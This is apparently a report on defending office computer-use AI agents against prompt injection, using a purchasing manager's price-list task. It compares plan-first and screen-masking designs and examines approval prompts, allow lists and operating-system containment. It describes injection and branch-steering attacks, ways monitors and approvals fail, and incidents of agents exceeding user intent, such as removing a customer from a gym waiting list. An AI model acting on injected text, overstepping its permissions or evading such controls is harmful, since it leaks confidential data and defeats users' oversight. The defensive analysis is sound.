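Some researchers accept that a model can be misled and design the agent so that the misled part can't decide what the agent does. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) divide the agent between two models. A planner receives the user's request and writes the whole plan before the agent opens a file or looks at the screen. A second model reads the screen and answers the questions in the plan, but it can't add a step.

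For the price list, the plan might be to open the supplier's file, read the prices, enter them in the cost workbook and email the finance team. If the file contains an instruction to send last year's costs, the model reading the file may well treat it as genuine. But the instruction has no effect, because the plan has no step that sends those costs anywhere.

Planning is difficult because the planner has to prepare for everything the screen might show. Each plan therefore contains many yes-or-no checks, such as whether a pop-up is covering the page, with a separate branch for each answer. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for function-calling agents in an earlier benchmark.

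Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld and improves some smaller models by up to 19%. The design remains vulnerable to what they call branch steering. A hostile page can't add a step, but it may trick the reading model into giving a false answer, which sends the agent down a branch the attacker prefers. For example, an advertisement disguised as a routine pop-up could lead the agent to a malicious website. The researchers tried checking the reading model's answers against the page's underlying structure and against a second model, but they expect any such check to be fallible.

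A false answer could also be a false price, and a fixed plan does not prevent the agent from copying that price into cell D7.

### Hiding the text instead of fixing the plan

Seip and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost usefulness with SA-CUA. Its planner can see the screen only after software has covered everything an outsider could have written. The software uses the accessibility tree to keep the application's own menus and buttons visible while hiding content such as the text of an email.

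If the planner needs a detail from the covered part, such as an email address, a second model reads it and the system checks it against a source the attacker doesn't control. For example, a colleague's address has to match the user's contact book. A lookalike address fails the check however convincing the email is, because the check doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

The researchers compared three agents on the same tasks, all using GPT-5.6 Luna as the main model. The plan-first agent followed the design by Foerster and colleagues.

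| | Unprotected agent | Plan-first agent | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text mixed into instructions: attacks that succeeded | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Same cases: innocent tasks completed | 98.5% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| Substituted details: attacks that succeeded | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Same cases: innocent tasks completed | 60.3% | 29.5% | 69.2% |
| No attack, 36 OSWorld tasks completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
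| No attack, 99 website tasks completed | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

Both protected designs stopped every attack, and SA-CUA still completed most of the tasks in the attack cases. With no attacker present, SA-CUA completed a third fewer tasks than the unprotected agent on OSWorld and nearly 50% fewer on the websites. The last two rows would matter most to an office because most working days involve no attack.

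The plan-first agent's 8.3% on OSWorld is a seventh of the unprotected agent's score, far below the 57% that Foerster and colleagues reported. The 57% was the best result among several models, while Seip and colleagues used a small selection of tasks, different models and their own software, and were testing a competitor to their own system. The performance lost by using a fixed plan probably lies between the two results and depends heavily on the task.

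SA-CUA's caution explains much of its loss. In a check on 160 screens, it never left an outsider's free text uncovered, but with GPT-5.6 Luna writing the rules, it also hid 61.8% of the content it could safely have shown. It used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times after adjusting for the discounts providers offer on repeated text. It protects only against manipulation, so the agent could still put confidential information in a public post by mistake.

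The approach does not work for some tasks. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets a certain condition, when the only information about that condition comes from the seller's description. The purchasing manager's price list has the same problem, because a part's new price appears only in the supplier's file and the system has nothing to check it against.

These designs are easier to apply to an agent that calls functions than to one that clicks. Foerster and colleagues point out that a function for sending email has a recipient, a subject and a text, so a program can apply a rule such as "only to the finance team". A click has only a position on the screen, and it might send a message, delete one or open an advertisement. The manager's agent could therefore be easier to protect if it sent the report through a narrow email tool than if it used Outlook with the mouse,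 even with the same model.

### What a simulated desktop can't show

The imitation offices differ from real ones in ways that could raise or lower the risk. They lack Outlook and Excel, and many of the tasks involve installing software or commenting on a programming project, which few purchasing managers do. The tests also leave out company mail filters, which might stop a lookalike email before the agent sees it, and colleagues in finance, who might query a strange report.

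Controlled tests can't measure how often an agent will meet hostile text. Seip and colleagues cite a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injections, or one for every 78,000 addresses. But an attacker who wants to learn a particular company's costs will write to its purchasing department, so the web average is a poor guide to how many injections reach that department's inbox. If agents at the company met ten hostile documents a year and each had a 3% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 26%.

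An attack success rate also counts every success equally, regardless of the harm done. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that subscribes to a post counts the same as one that leaks a file of passwords. Most tests restore the computer after each case, so they don't measure damage that builds up over time, such as from a mail rule that keeps forwarding invoices or a malicious instruction that colleagues copy from one report to the next.

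Test results also go out of date because models, interfaces and tools keep changing after release, as *Securing Computer-Use Agents* points out. An agent that passed every test in July may have a different model, a redesigned Outlook and two new connectors by December, a combination the July tests didn't cover.

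## Do approval prompts and allow lists keep an agent within bounds?

Approval prompts and allow lists limit an agent, but both work badly when they cover too much. People who face a long series of prompts approve nearly all of them, including dangerous ones. An allow list doesn't depend on a person's attention, but one broad enough to be convenient often permits far more than the job requires. Prompts are most useful for a few actions that are easy to understand at a glance and impossible to undo, such as emailing the purchasing manager's report.

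### The controls a user meets

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes three modes. In "Manually approve", Claude asks the user before it acts. In "Automatically approve", an automated check reviews each action and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. In "Skip all approvals", nothing checks the actions.

The automated check is now replacing the prompt as the default. A 22 October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. A manager who expects a prompt before every email should check the setting, and should also look for connector tools marked "Always allow", because most of those bypass the automated check as well as the prompt.

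Other controls apply to particular programs or operations:

| Control | What it decides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a tool call | Whether one action goes ahead | Anything the prompt doesn't show |
| Permission for an application | Whether the agent may operate a program such as Outlook | Everything that program can do |
| Blocked applications | Which programs the agent may never operate | Programs nobody thought to block |
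| Allow list | Which tools, objects or recipients the agent may use | Harmful uses of whatever is on the list |
| Confirmation for risky spreadsheet functions | Whether a formula may fetch outside data, run code or read files | Wrong figures and ordinary formulas |
| Draft | Whether a finished message leaves the mailbox | Anything the agent did before it wrote the draft |

Permission to use an application can undo a narrower limit on which files an agent can reach. Suppose the manager connects only the folder with the price list to Cowork, then allows Claude to operate Excel on the screen. Claude could use Excel's Open window to reach the payroll folder, because computer use isn't limited to connected folders. Cowork also asks before it permanently deletes a file, but Anthropic warns that this protection doesn't cover computer use either.

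### The price list under two settings

Suppose the supplier's list has 400 prices and the agent writes one cell per tool call. It also has to open the price list, open the workbook, save it, create the Word report, write the report's five sections, save the report and send the email. If the manager must approve every step, there are 411 prompts, which take about 34 minutes at five seconds each. The manager could have updated a good part of the workbook by hand in that time. If only the outgoing email needs approval, there is one prompt.

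In principle, the 411 prompts let the manager stop the agent before it opens the payroll file or changes an unrelated sheet. They are much less useful for catching a wrong price. A prompt to put 14.20 in cell D7 doesn't show that the price in the supplier's file is 12.40, so the manager would need to check that file to catch the error.

The single email prompt lets the manager check the recipient, the text and the attachments. But by then the agent may already have overwritten last year's costs, and the model provider has already received whatever the agent read. The prompt also covers only email, so a formula that contacts a website could leak the costs before the manager sees the email.

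A tool that writes the whole price column in one call would cut the 411 prompts to 12, one of which would contain all 400 prices. The manager could review the prices effectively if the host application showed old and new side by side, with the largest changes first. That prompt and the one for the email deserve some of the manager's attention, and the agent could do the rest without asking.

### How carefully people review

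Most of the published evidence comes from programmers who use Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

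A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

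If managers tired at the same rate, they would have about a 1 in 20 chance of catching a hostile change near the end of the 411 prompts. A single email prompt would avoid the fatigue, but more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fewer prompts help only if people also understand what they are approving.

Office workers might do better than the testers in Anthropic's study, who had no project of their own to lose and were judging computer commands, which are harder to read than email addresses. Anthropic also published the study to justify making its automated check the default. However, in the university study of harmless-looking attacks, people without technical expertise also approved most of the agent's suspicious requests.

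Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If employees can change the setting, a company that requires approval for every step may therefore end up with less review than one that requires it for only a few.

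People seem to pay more attention to a plan. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. The higher rate suggests that people read a plan before they answer. It doesn't measure how often they catch danger, since they may reject a plan because it takes the wrong approach. The purchasing manager could read a short plan that lists the files to open, the column to change and the recipients of the report. The agent would still have to stick to the plan, so some researchers have software enforce it.

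### Replacing the reviewer with software

In the same study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers caught only six that it missed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work.

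On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, an early version of the automated check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. In an office, it might treat "tidy up the supplier emails" as permission to delete them. Anthropic says the check doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high. This is consistent with the testers' poor average performance, because a manager who reads one important email closely can do much better than average.

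### What a prompt has to show

Even a careful user can approve data theft if the approval prompt doesn't show it. Claude for Excel's prompt to add a visualisation didn't show the formula that would leak the data, and Cursor's prompt to approve a tool call didn't show the private key inside it.

Anthropic's Claude for Excel now requires confirmation for certain functions, including those that fetch outside data, run commands or code, read files or reveal information about the computer. The list is sensible, but showing a complicated formula in full does little to help a manager who can't read it. A plain statement that the cell will send rows 5 to 40 to a website outside the company would be more useful.

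The description in an approval prompt also shouldn't come from the agent. If a hijacked model writes it, the manager may read a reassuring account of a harmful action. The host application can avoid this by building the prompt from the tool call. Anthropic takes a similar precaution with its automated check, removing Claude's own explanations from the material the check receives so that they can't cause a bad decision.

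The approval prompt for an email should show every recipient's full address, the final text and the attachments. It could also mark any address the manager has never written to, which would help the manager spot a lookalike that differs from a familiar address by one letter. Even then, a malicious email server could secretly send a copy to another address after the manager approves the email.

### Actions worth an interruption

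The outgoing report is well suited to an approval prompt because the agent sends it once per job, the manager knows who should receive it, and nobody can reliably recall it. Price changes in a workbook with a saved earlier version are frequent, hard to judge one at a time and easy to reverse, so comparing the two versions at the end is better than a prompt for each cell.

An Australian case shows what can happen without such a prompt. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) explains that the user hadn't explicitly approved this and that the agent couldn't reverse it. A prompt to approve removing another customer would have been easy to understand, and most people would presumably have refused.

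Some users already choose between automated and manual approval in much this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, who uses the automated check for all of his own coding and often leaves three or four sessions running. When Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he approves each item himself because other people will see the result. Anthropic likewise recommends manual approval for actions where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as sending messages or making purchases.

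For email, having the agent save a draft is often better than having it prompt for approval to send. The manager can open the message in Outlook, see it as the finance team will see it, and correct a figure before sending. The agent isn't waiting for an answer, so the manager has less pressure to click quickly. This works only if the agent can't send mail itself, including by clicking Send with the mouse.

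### Allow lists that permit too much

An allow list doesn't need anyone's attention, so it suits the routine steps that people approve without reading. For the price list, it might let the agent read one folder, write to one workbook and email three named people in finance. An instruction to send the costs to a stranger would then fail even if the model followed it. The list wouldn't stop the agent from entering a wrong price in the workbook or emailing a confidential file to finance.

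People often write much broader allow lists. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain system commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. This has almost the same effect, because the code can do nearly anything the user can.

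Office servers have the same problem. If the manager marks a tool that runs arbitrary Python as "Always allow", the allow list hardly limits the agent, even though it has only one entry. Anthropic's automated mode ignores rules that are known to be this broad, but the company admits that its catalogue of them "will inevitably be incomplete". An omission from that catalogue leaves a dangerous rule in force, while an omission from a strict allow list only blocks something useful, which the user will soon notice and ask for.

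Lists also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national security agencies wrote together, describes a hypothetical case similar to the manager's. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker later takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The agencies recommend approving particular versions of tools, checking them regularly and deciding on permission at each request, so that an old "allow" doesn't remain valid after circumstances change.

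### Vendors' own advice

Anthropic's support page on computer use strongly advises against using the feature to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents or contracts, process medical information, or work in apps that contain other people's personal information. Following this advice would rule out a good deal of ordinary office work, including work in almost any mailbox. Team and Enterprise plans don't include computer use, although an employee with an individual plan might still run it on a work computer.

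Claude blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency programs by default, but most of the rest is advice that users have to follow themselves. A manager can approve Outlook with one click, whatever the support page recommends. Anthropic also tells users not to schedule unattended tasks that send messages or touch sensitive files, and says that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf.

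Anthropic's advice on the Excel add-in is milder. The company doesn't recommend using the add-in for final client documents without human review, for calculations that an audit depends on without verification, or for highly sensitive models without proper controls. The manager could follow this advice by checking the workbook before sending the report, but the separate warning against suppliers' files would still apply.

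Microsoft took a harder line in October 2026, when Hayete Gallot, the head of Microsoft Security, wrote that "frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted" (quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions*). Gallot's reason was that agents are unpredictable and may depart from what people intended even without an attacker. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) compares agents to insiders, people who can do harm because a company has already given them access. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) had already advised companies not to trust agents blindly or give them more access than their role requires.

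Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*, reports that Microsoft's new Guardian Agents monitor other agents, detect risky behaviour and restrict their access. This proposed remedy doesn't depend on employees reading prompts. Microsoft sells these products, so its warning is also a sales argument. If Guardian Agents rely on frontier models themselves, Gallot's warning applies to them too.

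### Advice from national security agencies

In the joint guidance, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. On a strict reading, this advice rules out the price-list job as the manager has set it up, because the cost workbook is confidential and the agent can use the whole mailbox. The agencies also suggest that companies consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task before giving it to an agent.

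The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies that use agents to have a person approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. They say the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Anthropic's automated mode follows this advice only in part, because Anthropic and its customers write the rules but a model interprets them each time.

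The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unapproved actions. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the centre recommends human oversight of higher-risk activity and warns against relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It also prefers blocking network connections by default, with an allow list for those the agent needs.

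Accountants have received similar advice from ICAEW, whose *Cyber roundup* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found human review and good security practice critical to limiting the damage when a test went wrong. ICAEW suggests training staff on situations they could meet in their own jobs. A purchasing department might practise on a report addressed to a lookalike sender, since the programmers' results suggest that a general reminder to read prompts carefully would achieve little.

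Reviewers also have to keep up with the agent. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* describes an earlier notice from the same centre, which warned that agents' speed makes problems harder to spot. In August the centre therefore advised organisations to name a person responsible for each agent's operation and to make sure they can halt it immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and the model. For the manager's agent, a stop button would limit the damage from a bad approval if somebody noticed before the email went out.

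## How can the operating system confine an agent?

Windows and macOS can deny an agent access to a file or program even after a hostile document has misled the model. This kind of limit, called containment, doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and it needs the user's attention only when someone sets it up or changes it. It can keep the purchasing manager's agent out of the payroll folder, but it protects the cost workbook and the mailbox much less well because the agent needs both to do its job.

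### Four levels of containment

The weakest level is process isolation. Windows runs a program inside a boundary and blocks any file or network address that a policy doesn't allow. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends this mainly for code that a model writes, because it doesn't slow the work down. Under such a policy, a script written by the purchasing agent couldn't open the payroll folder or contact an unapproved server. A file library works well at this level because it needs access only to the workbook file. Controlling Excel through COM is harder because Excel would normally run outside the boundary. If the developer leaves the COM server outside too, the server keeps all the manager's access, and the boundary limits only the agent's scripts.

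Running the agent in a separate session and account confines it further. The agent has its own desktop, clipboard and keyboard input, so it can't read the emails on the manager's screen or type a price into the manager's draft. It also has none of the manager's saved logins. The separation makes office work more awkward, though. The agent can't correct the column the manager has just selected, because it can't see the manager's copy of Excel. Somebody also has to give the new account an Outlook mailbox, access to the workbook and probably an Office licence.

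An agent confined to its own process or session still shares a copy of Windows with the manager, so a flaw in Windows could let it escape. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. To escape from one, the agent would also have to get past the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from the real computer. Microsoft takes the possibility of escape seriously and cites research in which language models are learning to escape from sandboxes. But a virtual machine lacks the manager's programs, templates and network drives until somebody adds them, and its second copy of Windows uses memory and needs its own updates. Microsoft plans a lighter type of virtual machine, the micro-VM, for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code.

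The strongest level of confinement runs the agent on a disposable PC in the cloud. If hostile text takes over the agent, the company can discard that PC, along with any program the attacker installed on it. An Outlook rule that forwards invoices could survive, though, because Outlook usually keeps such rules with the mailbox on the mail server. The agent can't reach the manager's disk, so the manager has to put the price list and the workbook in online storage. The agent also can't reach systems that run only on the office network unless the company connects them to the cloud PC.

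### The agent workspace and its six folders

Microsoft first tried to confine office agents with the agent workspace, which it described in October 2025 and began giving to Windows testers that November. The workspace operates at the second level, and Microsoft chose a session over a full virtual machine because a session uses less memory and processing power. The user can do other things while the agent works.

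The agent's account could reach six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Many office workers keep nearly all their saved files in these folders. At first, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to all six. By December, Windows asked for consent, and the user could choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent. The choice applied to all six folders together, so a manager who wanted the agent to read a price list in Downloads also had to give it access to Documents.

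The agent could also open any folder available to all users of the computer and start any program installed for all users, which normally includes Office. Microsoft suggested limiting this access by installing programs for particular people or agents. Only an administrator could turn the feature on, and doing so turned it on for everyone who used the computer. A year later it was still a test feature. In October 2026, *AI apps want the keys to your computer* (Komando, 2026) listed it under "Experimental agentic features", still off by default.

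### A Windows registry for MCP servers

Putting the agent in its own session doesn't help much if its MCP servers keep running in the manager's. Microsoft therefore added the on-device registry, a list of the MCP servers on a computer that also controls access to them. Origin's *ODR* (2026), a technical study of the preview, describes how Windows places itself between the host application and the server:

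1. The host application asks the registry for a server, such as the one for File Explorer.
2. Windows identifies the application and checks whether policy allows the connection.
3. If the user hasn't decided already, Windows asks for consent and stores the answer.
4. Windows starts the server in a separate session under another account.
5. Windows passes messages between the two and records events such as tool calls.

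A server that runs this way can't reach the user's files without permission. According to Microsoft, it also can't reach the user's settings, credentials, programs or open windows. A badly written server would therefore expose much less than the desktop extensions in which Koi found bugs.

However, Microsoft's documentation in June 2026 listed several gaps. The most serious is that the user gives file permission to the host application, not to a single server. Suppose the manager lets a workbook server read Documents, and the same host application also uses a currency converter. The converter can then read Documents too, although it needs only an exchange rate. Contained servers can also use the internet, so a malicious converter could send those files away. Containment wouldn't have stopped the fake Postmark server from copying emails either, because sending emails over the internet was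 its normal function.

The second gap is that many servers can't run contained, because containment requires a Windows program in Microsoft's own app package. MCP bundles, the format of Claude's one-click desktop extensions, don't qualify, and neither do Python servers such as OfficeMCP in the form that PyPI distributes. Registration is also voluntary, so an AI application can start a server directly, without the registry. A setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors" lets uncontained servers run through the registry too. Microsoft intends the setting for testing and warns that it may expose the device to more threats.

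The boundary would also break many Office servers. A COM server in its own session couldn't reach the workbook open on the manager's screen or the Outlook profile already signed in, and access to these is the main reason for using COM. Its developer would have to redesign it to use a separate copy of Office.

This describes a preview of the feature, which Microsoft warned might change substantially before release. Microsoft could close the first gap by giving each server its own file permission.

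### Microsoft Execution Containers

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), software that lets developers choose an agent's level of containment without building the containment themselves. The finished version for Windows 11 followed in October. The developer or a company's IT department writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations the agent may use, and Windows enforces it.

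Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (MXC), gives this reason for having the operating system confine an agent: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Its example is a programming agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read the live server's settings to understand how the site works, but it might also change them to finish faster, which could take the site down. Under an MXC policy, the agent can read the settings but can't change them or the policy itself.

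A policy with separate read and write permissions could let the purchasing manager's agent read the supplier's file and last year's workbook, but write only to this year's workbook and the new report. The agent then couldn't overwrite last year's costs, even if it misread an instruction or an attacker manipulated it.

MXC can confine a single tool as well as a whole agent, so a developer could also put each MCP server in its own container. The currency converter then couldn't read the files opened for the workbook server, but the user would depend on the developer to set this up.

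According to *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026), when Windows blocks an action, the agent can tell the user why, look for a safe alternative, or ask for more access. The last option brings back approval prompts and their weaknesses, since an attacker who can't get past the policy may still get the agent to request the access the attack needs.

So far MXC mostly serves programmers. Millward lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the products that support it, and Claude Code among those expected to. In June, Microsoft said the first release of MXC's separate sessions would be non-interactive, so the agent would have no desktop to click on. That suits a script that edits files, but it rules out computer use and is a poor fit for controlling Office through COM.

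### Windows 365 for Agents

A company can isolate agents that click through Office by running them on the cloud PCs of Windows 365 for Agents, which Microsoft had released to all business customers by June 2026. The company's IT department manages the PCs, and the agent works entirely apart from the employee's own machine.

In November, Microsoft loosened the separation where it had hindered work. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview in which agents on cloud PCs can use applications on a company's own network. For the purchasing manager, that might include an old ordering system with no programming interface. This access makes the agent more useful, but a hijacked agent could also reach the ordering system, within the permissions of its account.

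The same announcement introduced a private preview of persistent cloud PCs for long-running processes. A persistent PC can keep its programs and unfinished work between jobs. It can also keep anything harmful an earlier job left behind, so it loses part of the benefit of a disposable PC.

Microsoft says its business operations team uses the service to process large numbers of transactions, from price quotes to payment. This work suits a cloud PC because it is repetitive and a company can set up the accounts once. The setup would be hard to justify for a manager who wants ten minutes of help with one workbook.

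### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork can run on Anthropic's servers or on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* (June 2026) describes the second arrangement, in which Anthropic divides the agent's work between two places.

Any code that Claude writes runs in a Linux virtual machine, which has its own limits on network traffic and system calls. The rest runs directly on the computer, including the agent loop, reading and writing files in connected folders, fetching web pages, and local MCP servers. Cowork's own permission system confines these parts, not the hypervisor, so a bug in Cowork's file checks could have the same kind of effect as the one in Anthropic's Git server. Computer use also runs outside the virtual machine because it operates programs on the real desktop.

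One job can therefore involve three kinds of protection. A script that adds up the new prices runs in the virtual machine. Cowork's permission system controls whether Claude can open the supplier's file from a connected folder. If Claude then clicks Send in Outlook, the click takes effect in the manager's session, with the manager's login. A manager who has heard that Cowork "runs in a virtual machine" could easily assume, wrongly, that the click also happens inside it.

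If the virtual machine fails to start, Cowork reports only that code can't run and continues to use its file and web tools, which shows that much of the agent's work doesn't depend on the virtual machine. On computers they manage, companies can remove some of the exposure by using two separate settings to block local MCP servers and desktop extensions. With both blocked, an agent couldn't use an Office COM server.

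### What Apple changed in autumn 2026

macOS takes a different approach, in which the agent stays in the user's session and the system limits what each application can do there. An application may need permission to open files in the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, and users can review these permissions one application at a time, as Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac* explains. Full Disk Access overrides most such limits. Apple created it for programs such as backup software, which have to read everything.

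On 2 October 2026, Apple warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed people's files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding. Apple said the risks would "grow substantially" as AI agents became more capable and autonomous (quoted in Gruber, 2026, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*). Apple named no product, but Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, thinks it was clearly responding to the journalist Jason Aten, who had written that Meta's agent, Muse, uploaded his messages without permission.

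The facts of that case are disputed. Meta says Muse needs both Full Disk Access and a separate connector before it can read messages. Aten says he refused the connector and later found it switched on. Either way, Full Disk Access had already removed the operating system's protection, leaving only a setting inside Muse to protect the messages.

Apple's new controls appeared in November, in the second test version of macOS 27.3. Until then, a single switch had let an application send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other program. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reports that Apple split this switch into two settings, Accessibility for assistive technology and System & App Protection Override for automation. The automation setting lets the user choose which programs an application may control, for example Mail but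 not Messages. The purchasing manager could let an agent control Excel and Outlook but no other programs.

Users can also make an application ask for permission each time, and an indicator shows when one program is controlling another. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that testers have already complained that they can't dismiss the indicator.

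Users can still grant full access, but it now takes several steps. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes a dialog whose default button lets the user choose folders. To grant everything, the user has to click a red button for each type of data, then enter a password. The warning appears once, before the agent starts, and lists what the user is about to expose.

Tsai, who develops Mac software, objects that an application can't tell the system which folders it needs, so the user has to work it out from the developer's instructions. Tsai also objects that there is no read-only option. The manager can't let an agent read last year's costs without also letting it change them, whereas an MXC policy on Windows can grant read-only access. In *System & App Protection Override*, Tsai adds that Apple uses the word "control" for different permissions in different places, and that controlling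 a program can give indirect access to its data. For example, an agent allowed to operate Outlook can read the mailbox on the screen, even if macOS blocks its access to the mailbox files.

The new limits also apply only to new requests. If a manager gave an AI application Full Disk Access in September, the application keeps that access after the update unless the manager removes it in the settings.

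### Separate accounts and audit logs

When an agent works under the manager's account, the company's logs record its actions as the manager's. If an accountant discovers in March that a supplier's bank details were changed in January, the log will show the manager's name. It may be impossible to tell whether the manager made the change, the agent made it by mistake, or an attacker misled the agent into making it.

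Giving the agent its own account partly answers this question. In MXC's separate sessions, Windows attributes everything the agent does to the agent's identity, which can be local to the computer or come from Entra, Microsoft's login service for organisations. A company can then give the agent fewer permissions than the manager has, and can suspend its account without locking the manager out. Microsoft's 2025 principles for Windows agents also call for permissions that expire, no more access than the user has, and an audit log that reveals tampering. These principles were design goals and did not necessarily describe finished features.

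Many agents need to stay in the user's session because they work on whatever the user has open. For these, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a weaker substitute. Windows tags the agent's processes so that investigators can recognise them later, but the tag itself doesn't limit what the processes can reach. The central tools were also not ready when Microsoft released MXC in October. Microsoft said that Entra would "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's on local computers, and that administrators would soon be able to monitor MXC containers through Agent 365, its management service for agents.

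Containment can also hide an agent from the people who supervise it. Companies use endpoint detection software to watch their computers for signs of an attack, but Anthropic warns that such software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. In June 2026, Cowork's activity was also missing from Anthropic's audit logs, compliance service and data exports. A company could still collect records through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending activity data to monitoring systems, but it had to set this up itself.

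Even a complete log may not be enough to distinguish a successful job from an attack. It might show that the agent opened the price list, changed 400 cells and sent one email, but many successful attacks would leave the same entries as a successful job. Somebody would need the contents of the price list, the cells and the email to tell which had happened.

### The price list inside a container

Suppose the company lets the agent open only one folder, which contains the supplier's file, the cost workbook and the new report, and gives it a mailbox for sending the report. Hostile text in the price list then misleads the model.

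| What the agent tries | Process container | Separate session and account | Virtual machine or cloud PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the payroll folder | Fails if the policy leaves the folder out | Fails unless the agent's account has access | Fails unless somebody has connected the folder |
| Use a login saved in the manager's browser | Fails for code inside the container | Fails | Fails |
| Install a harmful program | Depends on the policy | Affects mainly the agent's own account | Affects that machine, which the company can discard |
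| Email confidential costs to a stranger | Succeeds if the agent can send mail freely | Succeeds if the agent can send mail freely | Succeeds if the agent can send mail freely |
| Enter a wrong price in D7 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The first three rows show real progress over an agent that inherits everything in the manager's session (ambient authority). The last two rows hardly change from one column to the next, because those attacks use only what the company has deliberately provided. A stronger virtual machine doesn't prevent them when the workbook and the mailbox are inside it with the agent.

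Network rules can't do much to control who receives the email. A policy might allow connections only to Microsoft's mail servers and the model provider. But messages to the finance team and to a stranger go through the same mail servers, so a rule based only on the connection's destination would allow both. The company would have to limit recipients in the mail system itself or give the agent a tool that can send email only to the finance team. The connection to the model provider also has to stay open, so containment doesn't change how much of the workbook the provider receives.

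File rules have a similar limit because they apply to whole files. If a workbook has this year's costs on one sheet and last year's on another, Windows can't give the agent access to only one of them. The company could move the old costs to a separate file and either withhold that file from the agent or make it read-only. This small change would protect the old costs from mistakes as well as attacks.

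Giving the agent its own mailbox would help more than any change to the container. The manager could forward the supplier's message to that mailbox, where a hijacked agent would find a few price lists instead of ten years of correspondence. The agent would also have to write under its own name rather than the manager's, which might make a strange request for payment less convincing. The finance team would still receive whatever report the agent sent.

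Operating system controls can't determine whether the number in D7 is correct. Windows can establish that the agent's account was allowed to change the cell, and record when it did so, but it can't establish that the supplier's real price was 12.40. A plan-first design can't either. Somebody has to check the workbook against a source that the attacker couldn't have altered, such as a signed contract or a call to the supplier on a known phone number.
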